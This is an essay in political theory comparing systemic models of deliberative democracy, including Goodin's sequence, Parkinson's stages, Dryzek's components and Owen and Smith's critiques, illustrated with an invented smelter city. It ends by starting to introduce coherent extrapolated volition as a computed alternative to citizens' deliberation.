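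Parkinson later gave a shorter version of this test, which Owen and Smith quote. A system is deliberative to the extent that it enlarges the pool of perspectives, claims, narratives and reasons available to decision makers, provided that the decision makers themselves deliberate. Under this test, it does not matter how the perspectives arose. Owen and Smith object that a reform could enlarge the pool merely by splitting society into more hostile groups. The smelter's owner could also enlarge it by paying for ten campaign groups, which would do little to improve the council's deliberation.

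Neblo and White also amend the model. Politicians shape public opinion as well as receive it, because their own conflicts "stage" the choices that citizens can accept or reject. Residents of the poor district may have begun to talk about closing the smelter only after a councillor proposed it. If so, an assessor who found the council and the public in agreement could not conclude that the public had led the council.

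### Everyday talk

In her 1999 essay on everyday talk, Mansbridge mainly wanted theorists to study a wider range of talk, because she thought they paid too much attention to formal political forums. People also reason together at home and at work about what to do, whether or not a government will ever decide the matter. Words such as "male chauvinist" and "homophobia" entered this talk through contact between activists in their enclaves and everyone else.

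On this approach, the assessor of the invented city would listen to smelter workers and their neighbours as well as to the three sites in the table. The workers might come to think it unjust that one district breathes most of the smoke, and this would count as an achievement for the system even if the council never voted.

Mansbridge valued respect, consistency and open-mindedness, but she required only that "the system reflect those goods", not that every conversation do so. Owen and Smith write that this became a common refrain in later work, but that the claim about the system grew. In 1999 "deliberative system" was largely a reminder that many kinds of talk matter and that surrounding talk affects the quality of any deliberation. By 2012 theorists were treating all of that talk together as something that itself deliberates, which is much harder to establish. Everyday talk also leaves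 few records, so it is difficult to check whether it reflects any particular good.

### Goodin's sequence

In *Sequencing Deliberative Moments* (2005), the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed "distributed" deliberation, in which different agents play different parts. Theorists had usually pictured deliberation as the work of a single actor who shows every deliberative virtue at once. Goodin suggested that it might be "good enough" if the virtues appear one after another over a staged process.

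Goodin takes his stages from ordinary representative politics: the closed party caucus, parliamentary debate, the election campaign and the bargaining after the election. Each stage presumably contributes a different virtue. Party members can admit doubts in caucus, but in parliament they have to defend their position in public. A campaign involves far more people than either, and parties that need one another's votes after an election have to make concessions. No stage meets the standards of good deliberation alone. Owen and Smith report Goodin's claim that the stages together can meet them if each virtue appears at some point, in the right order or combination, and if the stages affect one another for the better.

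Researchers have found such differences between sites. *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites* gives figures for Europolis, a deliberative poll of citizens from across the European Union, and for parliamentary debates in Switzerland, the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. About 39 per cent of the parliamentary contributions contained a sophisticated or in-depth justification, against about 10 per cent at Europolis. These figures support the starting point of Goodin's argument, that different virtues are found in different places, but they do not show that the virtues combine.

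The campaign looks like the weakest stage. According to *Deliberative Campaigns* (2025), elites often run ordinary campaigns as one-way communication aimed at narrow groups of voters. Such campaigns reach many people but give them little chance to answer. Goodin calls his sequence "deliberative Schumpeterianism", after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described democracy as a competition between leaders for votes. Critics object that the sequence requires no deliberation among citizens.

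An assessor using Goodin's model would judge the invented city favourably, because each function has a site that performs it well. The assessor would still have to check that the sites came in the right order and helped one another.

### Parkinson's stages

Parkinson's 2006 version follows a single decision through four stages: define, discuss, decide and implement. He assigns different roles in these stages to activist networks, experts, officials, the media, elected assemblies, small forums such as minipublics, and direct methods such as referendums. He acknowledges that the scheme is highly stylised. In the invented city, the residents would do most to define the problem, the committee and the assembly would discuss it, and the council would decide.

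Parkinson agrees with Goodin that timing is critical, but he wants citizens to reason together somewhere in the sequence. He thinks it would be a "strange deliberative system indeed" where no part met deliberative democratic standards. If the city cancelled its assembly, the best remaining scores would be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, which still look good. Parkinson would object to this more strongly than Goodin, because the assembly is the only site where ordinary citizens reason together with much respect.

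His last stage also changes an assessor's verdict, because it covers what happens after the vote. Suppose the council lets the smelter stay open if the owner installs filters. Officials and the company's engineers must then agree on what counts as an adequate filter, long after the protesters have gone home. *Deliberating downstream* describes how better-resourced groups, especially businesses and technical experts, use their discretion in such low-profile settings to "wriggle" away from costly duties.

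### Dryzek's seven components

Dryzek developed Habermas's two tracks into a longer list. Owen and Smith give its fullest version, which comes from a 2014 book by Hayley Stevenson and Dryzek:

- private sphere: the everyday talk that Mansbridge described;
- public space: where citizens, activists and journalists argue with few restrictions;
- empowered space: where people make authoritative collective decisions, as in a parliament;
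- transmission: the means by which public space influences empowered space;
- accountability: the duty of those who decide to explain themselves to the public;
- meta-deliberation: deliberation about the deliberative system itself;
- decisiveness: how far the system determines what happens, compared with other political forces.

Dryzek uses "accountability" literally, to mean giving an account. He explains in *Global Democratization* (2011) that officials can owe the public an account even where voters cannot remove them, so the components of a deliberative system can describe international politics as well as a state.

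Dryzek judges a system by how far it is authentic, inclusive and consequential. Authenticity depends on people justifying their positions and reflecting on them. Inclusion depends on whether those affected, or their representatives, have the opportunity and capacity to take part. A system is consequential when its deliberation affects outcomes.

The table of scores makes it easy to overlook whether deliberation has consequences. Suppose the smelter's foreign owner had already decided to shut the plant the following year, whatever the council did. The committee, the protesters and the assembly would keep their scores, and the sequence would remain in order, but the deliberation would have no effect on the smelter's future, a problem Dryzek's test would reveal immediately.

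He also explains what makes a group of practices a system. International politics has many democratic practices, including protests at summits, forums of activists and citizens' panels. Dryzek calls such a mixture a "soup" when the practices have no stable relationship to one another or to centres of power. A system has differentiated and ordered components that people can connect to collective outcomes. If nobody on the council reads the committee's report or the assembly's recommendations, the invented city has a soup, even if each of its three forums is good.

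In *Room for a View*, the British charity Involve adapted the list to the United Kingdom and assessed the condition of each component. Involve treated public space as healthy when a wide range of views are visible and affect one another, and applied a similar test to parliament.

Dean and colleagues distinguish theorists who start from functions, such as Mansbridge and her co-authors, from those who start by mapping arenas, such as Dryzek. An assessor can use a map of arenas to notice a missing connection and a list of functions to decide whether it matters. In *A Systemic Theory of Democracy*, Victor Sanchez-Mazas (2024) says that models vary partly because theorists seldom confront one another's accounts. He also asks why anyone should judge voting by its contribution to deliberation if democracies need both. An assessor of the invented city could reasonably value the council's vote because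 it gives each elected member equal power, whatever it adds to the discussion.

### What gets lost between forums

All the models that divide a decision among forums depend on transmission. Someone has to carry the committee's findings to the assembly, and the assembly's conclusions to the council. Neblo and White compare this to translation and set out four conditions for it. People in one forum need to know what people in the other are doing (awareness). They must be able to put the other forum's results into their own terms without distorting them (translatability). They need to engage with those results without dismissing them or accepting everything (receptivity). They also need room to act on what they learn (flexibility).

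The committee's report could fail any one of these conditions. Members of the assembly may not hear of it, may not understand its units, or may dismiss it as the council's propaganda. They may also receive it after they have drafted their recommendation, when they can only vote yes or no on it.

Translatability involves a conflict that better organisation cannot wholly remove. Simplifying a message helps it pass from site to site but may remove the part that mattered, while a precise message resists distortion but is harder to follow. Neblo and White mention the game of telephone, in which a whispered sentence gets garbled as it passes along a line of players, even though nobody is trying to change it. They also doubt that interest groups translate the public's wishes very well, but these groups deal with officials often, so the wishes they do pick up are more likely to get through.

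Small losses add up quickly. Suppose that each link in the invented city carries 70 per cent of the reasons that people put into it, and that the committee's reasons must cross two links, to the assembly and then to the council. The committee's 0.9 for informed judgment becomes

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.44.

The assembly would have done better to rely on its own 0.7, which crosses only one link and arrives as 0.49. For the committee's contribution to arrive at 0.8, each link would have to carry about 94 per cent. The calculation is crude, since one decisive finding may get through when a dozen minor ones are lost, but it shows that a system can have an excellent site for every function and still deliver poor deliberation to the people who decide.

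Neblo and White suggest redundancy as a partial remedy. Suppose a second chain of two links, perhaps through local newspapers, also runs from the committee to the council. If each reason has a 70 per cent chance of crossing each link, it has a 49 per cent chance of arriving by either chain and about a 74 per cent chance of arriving by at least one. The 0.44 rises to about 0.67. This calculation assumes that the chains are independent. If the newspapers copy the assembly's press release, the second chain adds almost nothing.

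### Why order matters

Multiplying the shares gives the same result in any order, but the order of the sites determines how many links each contribution must cross. Suppose the protest comes first, then the committee, then the assembly and finally the council, and people at each site pass on what they have only to the next. The protest's 0.9 for inclusion crosses three links and arrives as 0.31, while the assembly's 0.9 for respect crosses one and arrives as 0.63. If the city reverses the order of the three sites, these two figures change places. (Respect does not travel the way a report does, so this part of the arithmetic is looser.)

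Order also changes what people do at each site. If the residents blockade the gates before the committee settles its questions, the experts may study children's lungs as well as jobs. If the blockade comes afterwards, the experts may do excellent work on a question that leaves out the poor district. The best-score method would give the same result either way.

Dryzek has the most specific proposal about order. Evidence from inside forums suggests that legislators are better at justifying positions and citizens in minipublics are better at reflecting on them. He doubts that one forum can be very good at both, so he would link a "Chamber of Justification" to a "Chamber of Reflection". Similarly, in a jury trial, lawyers argue for each side without being expected to weigh the case impartially, and the jurors weigh it without the lawyers present.

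Dryzek's order is justification, then reflection, then decision. The Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review follows it, since the jury examines the campaigners' arguments before the state's voters decide. Usually, though, a minipublic sends its report to a legislature, which puts reflection first. Legislators then argue along party lines, and nobody reflects on those arguments before the vote. The invented city has the same problem if its councillors debate only after the assembly has finished. They could fix it by holding their main debate earlier and asking the assembly to examine the arguments.

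Dominique Leydet, whose work Dryzek discusses, would rather change how legislators behave by encouraging dissent within parties. In 2013 the British government could not count on its backbenchers to support military intervention in Syria, so ministers had to answer their opponents' arguments instead of avoiding them. Dryzek replies that this improved justification but gave the wider public no way to have influence through its own reflection. He suggests turning upper houses into chambers of randomly selected citizens who would deliberate but not legislate, though he proposes this as an experiment for places such as New Zealand and Nebraska, which have only one chamber.

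Even within one conversation, the order of contributions can affect the result. Equality by Lot's *Problems with Deliberative and Allotted Decision-Making* (2012) discusses Goodin's work on this and quotes the argument that early remarks may send a conversation down one path instead of another. The post compares this to a Polya urn. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. After many draws the proportion of red balls settles, but it can settle anywhere between none and all, depending largely on the early draws.

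If discussions worked like this, two equally careful assemblies could hear the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions because different people spoke first. But members of an assembly can rebut an early speaker, and the urn has no equivalent of rebuttal. How well the analogy holds therefore depends on how often people do this.

Nicole Curato's *A Sequential Analysis of Democratic Deliberation* (2012) gives a more constructive account of the order of moves within a single exchange. She argues that certain norms and tactics have specialised functions at particular moments, so a move that would spoil one part of an argument may help another.

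### Forum, system and polity

By 2017 Dryzek thought that the systemic approach lacked something more basic than a theory of order. Mansbridge and her co-authors tell assessors to judge the system as a whole, but in his view they give no effective way to do it. Inclusion is hard to judge this way because a system's inclusion is not simply the sum of the inclusion in its parts. An internet troll who joins a debate adds one participant but may drive out several others. Excluding some people can also help. Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond studied a citizens' forum open only to disempowered people and found that its members became more competent and more appreciative of diverse arguments. In the invented city, the blockade scores 0.9 for inclusion, but it may frighten smelter workers away from the assembly.

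Dryzek judges a deliberative system by its effects on the polity, by which he means a political community whose members share some norms for dealing with one another. He calls these integrative norms. They may be widely shared ideas, such as sustainable development, or rules of conduct, such as settling disputes by argument instead of violence. A system does well when it helps people develop and criticise these norms competently, inclusively and as equals.

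Dryzek uses organised climate denial to show what this adds. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argued that such campaigns, like earlier ones about smoking, mainly aimed to create the appearance of a scientific debate where there was none. Journalists who believed in balance then gave time to both sides. Dryzek thinks the 2012 essay's discussion of partisan media overlooks the norm of balance, which the campaigners exploited and people needed to question.

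Dryzek's example of success is Scotland before the 2014 independence referendum. Turnout was 85 per cent, compared with the usual 55 to 60 per cent at general elections, but he gives more weight to what people discussed. In bars, workplaces and homes they argued about what kind of country they wanted and what it meant to be Scottish. He might also judge the invented city favourably if its people began to question why the poorest district always gets the pollution, even if the council made a poor decision about the smelter.

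This standard fits deliberative theory well, since it concerns whether people can examine the terms on which they live together. But measurement is still a problem. Dryzek supplies no scale for the health of a polity's norms, and he says he knows of no analysis of the Scottish campaign as a deliberative system. Someone who remembers the campaign mainly for its bitterness might interpret the same events differently. The standard also gives reformers little to work with. They can design a forum easily and a system with more difficulty, but integrative norms are largely outside the control of people who write constitutions, so Dryzek still relies on forums and the links between them to improve deliberation.

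## Whether a system can be deliberative when its parts are not

All the models of divided labour excuse some people from the rules of good discussion. Hecklers and campaigners need not listen to anyone, provided that others make good use of what they do. Owen and Smith accept that such people often help others to deliberate, but deny that this is enough to make the whole arrangement deliberative.

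### Decisions without discussion among citizens

Owen and Smith take the core of the theory to be that laws are legitimate when free and equal citizens justify them to one another by actually deliberating. They argue that a system could pass the systemic test with little or no such deliberation. In Goodin's sequence, only politicians deliberate, while citizens choose between party platforms. In the 2012 book, Simone Chambers explored how surveys of public opinion might make mass democracy possible, and Parkinson remarked in his conclusion that it "would be ironic indeed" if the public in a deliberative system were mostly passive. Owen and Smith think the usual accounts do not rule out such a passive public.

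A theorist could defend such a system by appealing to functional equivalence, the claim that an arrangement is as good as real deliberation if it yields decisions equally responsive to reasons. Suppose the council in the invented smelter city sends interviewers to every household, records every reason people give for or against closing the plant, and weighs them all fairly. If responsiveness is all that matters, the residents lose nothing by never meeting one another. (Nor would it matter if a computer did the weighing.)

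Owen and Smith think that Goodin assumes this equivalence without showing it, and that two things are lost. One is that citizens who deliberate together can see themselves as equals who are working towards a shared judgment and taking up each other's standpoints. Someone who has only answered an interviewer's questions cannot see themselves this way, even if the council took the answers seriously. Owen and Smith think this self-understanding helps make people's acceptance of the laws stable.

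Conversation can also produce new reasons. A smelter worker and a mother from the polluted district might discover in talking that they both distrust the owner more than they disagree with each other, and begin to argue for a public buyout that neither had considered before. The interviewers could not have recorded that argument, because it did not exist when they called. Owen and Smith describe this as the difference between "we, together" and "we, all", and compare it to Rousseau's distinction between the general will, which aims at the common interest, and the will of all, which is only the sum of private wills.

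The point about new reasons is partly a factual claim, and Owen and Smith do not show how often discussion among citizens produces reasons that a well-designed sequence would miss. Politicians who bargain after an election also invent options that nobody had proposed. But Goodin's model works only if such a sequence is equivalent to discussion among citizens, so its defenders need to provide the evidence. The point about self-understanding is harder to answer, because better decisions would not resolve it. But in a country of millions, few citizens reason together about any given law, so a theorist who makes such reasoning a condition of legitimacy may have to conclude that hardly any law is legitimate.

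Owen and Smith suspect that Goodin offers his sequential model as a second best because he presupposes that people cannot realistically reason together. They suggest he may share David Hume's doubts about how far reason moves anyone. They allow that the model might be a sensible design for a democracy, but think it fits badly with deliberative democracy as an ideal.

They also make an argument that should worry even someone who cares only about good decisions. Politicians depend on citizens to supply perspectives and reasons, and to elect people who can deliberate well. Citizens presumably learn to do these things partly by deliberating. A system that leaves citizens out of deliberation may therefore work well for a while but gradually lose the abilities it depends on. Parkinson's short test covers only the pool of reasons and how decision makers treat it, so it would not detect the decline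 until the pool had already shrunk.

### Pauline Hanson and her targets

The hardest example concerns Pauline Hanson, a populist Australian politician. Dryzek wrote in 2010 that she had little commitment to deliberative norms and "was not averse to racial stereotyping". He still thought she had made Australia more deliberative in at least one sense. Some ways of thinking about the country had been marginal, not yet clearly formed, or so familiar that nobody discussed them. Her campaigns brought them into the open, where people could have engaged with them. Dryzek made a similar point about sectarian rhetoric in Northern Ireland before the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. He concluded more generally that one cannot infer a speech's effects on the system from the speaker's intentions.

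Owen and Smith agree with the general lesson but reject how Dryzek applies it. Hanson's support probably did show that many voters felt excluded from democratic politics, and it was useful for other people to learn this. But Dryzek claims that her rhetoric improved the system, and its usefulness as information is not enough to show that. The rhetoric would also have to be better than other ways of getting the same views discussed, such as a politician voicing the same grievances without insulting anyone. Dryzek does not show that it was. He says only that her rhetoric "could have allowed" public engagement, and he concedes that the exchanges that followed were not always healthy.

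The more serious objection is about the people she talked about. Owen and Smith write that her rhetoric was regularly racist and often aimed at particularly vulnerable groups. It therefore weakened their standing as free and equal members of the polity, which deliberative democracy is supposed to protect. Anyone who counts the episode as a gain for the system treats them as a means to other people's deliberation.

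Totals can hide this kind of loss. Suppose an assessor rates each citizen's capacity to deliberate from 0 to 10. In one society, all 100 citizens score 5, for a total of 500. In another, 50 citizens score 9 and 50 score 2, for a total of 550. If only the total matters, the second society is better, although half its members can hardly take part. Owen and Smith compare this problem to John Rawls's complaint that utilitarians, by adding up everyone's welfare, do not take seriously that people are separate persons.

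Dryzek has conceded part of the point. In their 2014 book, he and Hayley Stevenson warned that theorists who look at the whole system may become "too forgiving" and should not be quick to find benefits in undeliberative practices. The 2012 essay goes further by judging the parts as well as the whole and counting mutual respect among a deliberative system's functions. But Owen and Smith doubt that the respect requirement works on either reading. If every part must show respect, the essay's tolerant remarks about Tea Party protests make little sense unless "respect" means almost nothing. If respect matters only overall, a system might score well because most people respect one another, even if they all despise a minority.

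This criticism is slightly unfair to the essay. The democratic function it describes also rules out unjustified exclusion, so rhetoric that drove a minority out of public life would fail. But the rule covers only exclusion, and people can suffer a great deal of contempt before they stop taking part.

Owen and Smith suggest, as one remedy, a "deliberative minimum" that every part of a system must meet. They would allow exceptions like those that Archon Fung, one of the eight co-authors, defended in 2005. Fung argued that the worse oppressed people's political circumstances are, the further they may depart from deliberative norms. A blockade by residents who have written to the council for ten years without an answer is easier to justify than one by people who have not tried writing. An advantage of Fung's rule is that it depends on the circumstances of the people who act, whereas Dryzek looks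 at the eventual effects on everybody. But Hanson's voters might also say that nobody had listened to them, so somebody would still have to decide whose exclusion was real.

### Justifying the exceptions

Dennis Thompson worried about dividing deliberative labour well before he co-wrote the 2012 essay. In 1999 he and Amy Gutmann objected that Mansbridge's looser standards for everyday talk gave little guidance about which talk was good enough. In 2008 he doubted whether the division of labour could be sustained and coordinated. Nobody is in charge of a deliberative system. For example, the council cannot order the newspapers to report the assembly's reasoning, and the protesters do not plan their blockade around the expert committee's work. An official with the power to coordinate all the parts might dominate the system. Mansbridge and her co-authors hope the parts will correct one another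 without one.

Thompson accepted that some practices in a deliberative democracy need not be deliberative, but he also wanted people to justify each of these by deliberation "at some point in time". They can do this through meta-deliberation, which Dryzek lists among the components of a system. For example, Milstein (2021), in *Justification Crisis*, points out that a secret ballot works only if voters do not have to give anyone their reasons, so people cannot deliberate within it. They can still deliberate about whether to have secret ballots. Thompson suggested that a citizens' assembly could examine questions of institutional design in this way.

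Dryzek adopts Thompson's condition as a safeguard against excusing too much. But he also thinks deep and widespread debate about the character of the system is rare and usually comes with a constitutional crisis. A country may debate its electoral system once in a generation, but it will not debate each attack advertisement. Owen and Smith therefore find it unclear how anyone could justify the more ordinary exceptions. They add that meta-deliberation would not have helped Hanson's targets if participants had asked only whether the system as a whole had gained.

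The condition could require that people have actually justified a practice, or only that they could justify it. Most undeliberative practices in existing democracies fail the stricter version. The weaker version excludes very little, because a clever defender can usually find an argument. It also revives Owen and Smith's complaint about substituting possible discussion for real discussion.

Claudia Landwehr offers a way out by treating meta-deliberation as a constant part of ordinary public debate. People complain about heckling, money in politics and biased newspapers even when there is no constitutional crisis. But wealth and prejudice distort public debate too, so someone should also examine whether that debate is fair, then whether the forum for that examination is fair, and so on. Milstein calls this the problem of meta-deliberative regress.

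Dryzek argues that the regress stops in practice, though no institution can stop it formally. People go on accepting an arrangement until large numbers of them reject it. This is probably accurate, but it does not show that the regress stops in the right place, since people may put up with a bad arrangement because they have no effective way to challenge it. His advice to treat every agreement about the system as provisional helps only if somebody can reopen the question.

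### Two other ways to think about systems

Owen and Smith sketch two alternatives. The first keeps the ideal of deliberative democracy but changes what theorists should look for in a system. It starts from the deliberative stance, in which a person relates to others "as equals engaged in the mutual exchange of reasons", as if they were trying to reach a shared practical judgment. People can take this stance in a parliament or at a bus stop, even if no decision follows. On this view, newspapers, parties, protests and shopping habits may make the stance easier or harder to take, but they are not themselves deliberative.

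Under this approach, an assessor in the smelter city would ask whether the blockade made residents and workers more able and willing to reason with one another as equals, and which of them it affected, rather than whether it raised the city's total score. Owen and Smith give priority to an equal distribution of this ability. Citizens may set that priority aside in a particular case after meta-deliberation, but those who would lose out should have some special power over the decision, such as a qualified veto.

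Thompson pointed out to Owen and Smith that citizens throughout a society could reason together while their government ignored them. A society could spread the deliberative stance more widely than another yet respond less well to the deliberation it has. Owen and Smith accept this, and say that theorists must connect the places where citizens deliberate to those where people hold power. This brings back the problem of transmission, which they criticise others for handling badly but do not solve themselves.

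Their second alternative gives up the idea that a democratic system should be deliberative as a whole. By 2014 Mark Warren, another of the eight co-authors, had argued that deliberation and voting accomplish different political tasks, and that theorists had lost a great deal by presenting them as rival models of democracy. On this view deliberation is one practice among several, good for communication and for forming a collective will but less useful for other things. A theorist would study particular democracies and ask where deliberation belongs in each, where open conflict would be more appropriate, and how to protect deliberation where it is needed.

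Other writers have moved in the same direction. *Beyond deliberative systems* reviews four books that approach democratic systems through participatory innovation, social movements, conflict between opponents, and the idea of the common. But Jonathan Kuyper, who defends the systemic approach, argues that deliberation has to come first, because people can justify using other mechanisms, including the vote, only by deliberating about them. His argument may confuse two kinds of priority. People may need to discuss whether to have elections, but it does not follow that the value of elections lies in what they add to discussion.

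### Deferring to other people's deliberation

When a deliberative system divides labour, most people must usually accept conclusions that others reached. Cristina Lafont objects to this in *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2019), arguing that citizens govern themselves only if they can endorse the laws they must obey as at least reasonable. In her view, handing decisions to experts or minipublics is a shortcut around the slow work of persuading everyone else, and it requires "blind deference".

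For Lafont, deference is blind when citizens have no control over the people who decide. Some control gives them some reason to assume that the decisions are ones they would have endorsed after thinking the matter through with the relevant information. Citizens without control lack that reason, and though they may still have good grounds for deferring, they have stopped governing themselves on those decisions. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, her reply to critics, Lafont says that deliberation matters because it enables citizens to take part in a project of self-government. She defends judicial review on the same basis. A citizen who brings a case to court can force the majority to give reasons for a law, so courts let citizens contest decisions as well as letting experts make them.

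Goodin (2020) replies in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* that most deference is not blind. A passenger on a sinking ship obeys the captain because the passengers must coordinate their escape and the captain is best placed to direct it. A patient follows a doctor's advice because the doctor probably knows better. Both use their own judgment to decide whom to follow and how far. Citizens do the same when they take cues from a party or union whose values they share. Goodin argues that this critical assessment distinguishes non-blind from blind deference, and that democracy separately requires that people can control those they defer to.

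He applies this to a deliberative poll that James Fishkin held before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Many participants arrived opposed to letting parliament choose the president by a two-thirds vote, which they thought would produce a "politician's republic". Many of them changed their minds. They concluded that only parties could afford a national campaign, so a direct election was more likely to produce a party hack, while no party had ever held two-thirds of parliament by itself. Goodin thinks that a viewer who shared their original opinion and heard about the change on television could reasonably follow them. The viewer should not simply adopt the majority's verdict, since most participants might have had quite different values. What matters is how people who started with the viewer's own opinion moved. (In the referendum itself, Australians rejected the proposed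 republic, which would have had a president chosen in this way.)

Citizens might also have good reason to defer to majorities. Michael Taylor and Douglas Rae proved in 1969 that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each voter the best chance of getting the outcome she wants. Suppose three people vote on a series of proposals, and each is equally likely to be for or against any of them, whatever the others think. Under majority rule a voter loses only when both of the others disagree with her, so she gets her way 75 per cent of the time. If a single opponent could block a proposal, she would always win when she was against it but only a quarter of the time when she was in favour, or 62.5 per cent of the time overall. But this result depends on voters' opinions being independent. A voter who always disagrees with the same two people loses every time, and Lafont is especially worried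 about citizens whose views are permanently out of line with the laws.

Goodin adds that Lafont herself requires less than endorsement. She accepts that no real society will agree on every law, and asks instead for institutions through which dissenters can demand proper reasons for a law or a change to it. Dissenters may then see a law as reasonable enough not to oppose it actively. Goodin thinks they endorse the procedure because they trust it, and that deference to a minipublic would work the same way.

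This narrows the disagreement a good deal, but, as Goodin himself says, his answer justifies deference only by citizens who have accepted the reasons for it. It therefore supports a minipublic that gives advice, which each citizen may accept or reject. A minipublic with the power to make law would bind people who had never judged it trustworthy, so Lafont's objection still applies unless citizens have some way to contest the result. Some defenders of such bodies reply that a people can put a court or a central bank beyond its day-to-day control without deferring blindly, as long as it keeps the power to reverse the decision. This reply is fair for the people who made the choice but weaker for later generations, particularly if reversing it requires a constitutional amendment.

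Dryzek suggests that minipublics should send their arguments, not their conclusions, into wider public debate, which would meet much of Lafont's concern. Karpowitz and Raphael examined the reports of minipublics and found that some mainly announce decisions while others explain the reasoning behind them. A citizen who reads a report that explains its reasoning can check that reasoning and reject it, which is no loss from a deliberative point of view if the citizen does so after reflection.

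### Ignorant voters and idealised officials

Deference is reasonable only if people can choose whom to follow, and some critics doubt that voters know enough to do even this. In *Democratic Deliberation in the Modern World*, edited by Paul Gunn, contributors argued that modern societies are too complex, and voters too ignorant, partisan and apathetic, for deliberation to produce good outcomes, and that it may even polarise opinion. Kuyper reviewed the book in 2013 and, according to E-IR's *Author profile* of him, found the criticisms strong but suggested that the systemic turn might offer a defence.

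He developed that defence in an article two years later, where he argued that the critics had aimed at theories about single forums, in which every participant must be well informed. In a system, experts and ordinary citizens can check one another. Partisans can provoke discussion, and so can ignorant people when others try to correct them. A citizen who cares nothing about fisheries may deliberate seriously about schools. On his account, deliberative democracy remains a relevant ideal as long as deliberation in the system increases overall.

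Gunn replied in 2017, and Kuyper's rejoinder conceded more to expertise. Kuyper holds that experts are generally better than lay citizens at working out how to achieve the common good, though not at determining what it is. Because there are exceptions, and nobody can know in advance which experts are right, he thinks citizens should be able to change which experts have influence by voting parties out. He also declined to rely on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which some theorists use to argue that a diverse group will outperform a group of its ablest members. Other writers have disputed the mathematics. The theorem also assumes that the group agrees on what the problem is, whereas people need to deliberate about politics precisely when they disagree.

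The dispute is about how much a citizen must know to check an expert. Kuyper is right that it is less than the expert knows. Because the work is divided, a resident of the smelter city does not need to understand how lead particles settle in the lungs. But she still needs to know whether the owner paid for the committee's research and which councillors ignored its findings, and voters often don't know such things. Partisanship makes checking harder, because strong partisans may judge experts by whose side they seem to be on. Another problem is that Kuyper's standard is a total, and the overall amount of deliberation could rise while ignorant citizens took less and less part in it.

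Gunn's contributors think that citizens fall short, while Rikki Dean complains that theorists of deliberative systems idealise public administration. A theorist who thinks of a government agency as a forum may picture experts who exchange arguments and change their minds. But the inspector who checks the smelter's filters works under a manual, a budget and a manager, and may have to apply a rule she considers foolish without anyone asking for her reasons. If theorists assume that officials deliberate when they do not, they will overestimate how well officials can make up for the public's ignorance.

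### When people stop trusting the parts

Milstein considers what he calls a legitimation crisis, in which many citizens reject an important part of the system at once. He follows three parts through the Brexit referendum and the election of Donald Trump in 2016. In public debate, citizens form opinions about what they want. Parties turn these opinions into a few coherent programmes. Voting then turns a choice between programmes into a binding decision. Each part needs a story about why people should accept it, and the parties' story is that together they offer all the reasonable alternatives.

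A ballot records a choice but not the reasons for it, so the voting system cannot by itself show that a result expresses what the people want. For that, it depends on the parties and the debate before the vote. Milstein argues that the main British and American parties had grown more alike and more dependent on donors, the state and the mass media. Both Labour and Conservative governments, for instance, adopted austerity programmes after the 2008 financial crisis. When voters lost faith in the parties, a healthy public debate might have produced new programmes and leaders. But many people had also stopped trusting the media, so binding votes were held without serious proposals getting a proper hearing or bad ones being properly challenged.

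He calls the result a justification crisis, in which citizens cannot make sense of their decisions as ones they made together. He sees signs of one in the trouble successive prime ministers had getting a Brexit agreement through parliament, and in Gallup's figures for Trump's inauguration, when 45 per cent of Americans approved of him and 45 per cent disapproved. George W. Bush had begun with 57 per cent approval after a much more disputed election, and Barack Obama with 68 per cent.

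These signs show that the two countries were deeply divided, but not that failures of deliberation caused the division, and Milstein does not offer his account as a complete explanation. People who had voted to leave the European Union presumably had little trouble recognising the result as their own. Still, his argument exposes a weakness in the hope that one part of a system will make up for the defects of another. The parts can do this only while people trust them, and a failure in one may destroy trust in the next, or citizens may reject every forum for the same reason.

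### Which versions the objections reach

Goodin's sequence is most open to the complaint that it doesn't require citizens to deliberate. Parkinson's four stages largely avoid this complaint because he expects citizens to reason together at some point. So does Mansbridge's 1999 essay, which is mostly about citizens talking to one another. The 2012 essay falls somewhere in between, because it requires the system to include people on equal terms but would let many of them take part by marching or voting.

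The argument about Hanson's targets counts against any theorist who lets a gain in one place offset a wrong in another without setting a minimum, including Dryzek and, on respect, the 2012 co-authors. They could repair their versions by adopting the deliberative minimum, but would then lose some of the useful exceptions that made the systemic approach attractive. Lafont's objection applies to systems in which a small body decides for everyone, and has little force where that body only advises.

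Every version faces two difficulties. Somebody has to decide whether the good parts make up for the bad ones, and others can question their right to decide. Citizens also need enough knowledge to tell whom to trust. A theorist who relied on a single forum would face the same questions, since someone must choose its rules and its experts. So would Owen and Smith, whose veto requires people to agree on who is at a disadvantage. These difficulties are therefore reasons to be modest about any deliberative design, but they do not justify preferring one without a division of labour.

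Whether functional equivalence is a fatal assumption depends on how a theorist defines a system. *What is a deliberative system?* (Chan, 2023) contrasts a functionalist account with an interpretive one, in which a system is the product of its participants' beliefs and actions. On the interpretive account, whether citizens believe they are reasoning together affects what the system is, so the council that only sent out interviewers would have created a different kind of system from one in which the residents met. A functionalist could add this belief to the list of things a system should produce, but would then have to explain how anything other than real deliberation could make the belief true.

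## Computed reflection: one procedure that outputs values

The council that sent interviewers to every household in the smelter city still had to weigh the answers itself. Suppose it instead had a computer work out what each resident would think about the smelter after learning the facts, hearing the arguments and talking to the neighbours, and then combine the results.

Anyone who designs such a procedure has to decide whose views go in, how the computer extrapolates each person's views, how it combines the results, when it stops, and what an AI does with the output. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has an answer to each question, although some are only sketches.

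### What a person would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, calls Fred's choice of A his "decision" and says his "volition" is for B, because he would have chosen B if he had known where the diamond was. A friend who knows this and hands him box A is not really helping him.

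The step from decision to volition is short in this case. It is much longer if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and someone asks him how to program a powerful AI. He would need years of education to answer, and chance events during those years might change his answer. Still, some of his present wishes apply. He would not want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

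Yudkowsky uses the word "dynamic" for a procedure that takes in knowledge about a person and outputs that person's volition. He does not specify one. At the crucial point he writes that the AI does "something complicated", so CEV is a set of requirements for a procedure that nobody has yet written.

### Whose views go in

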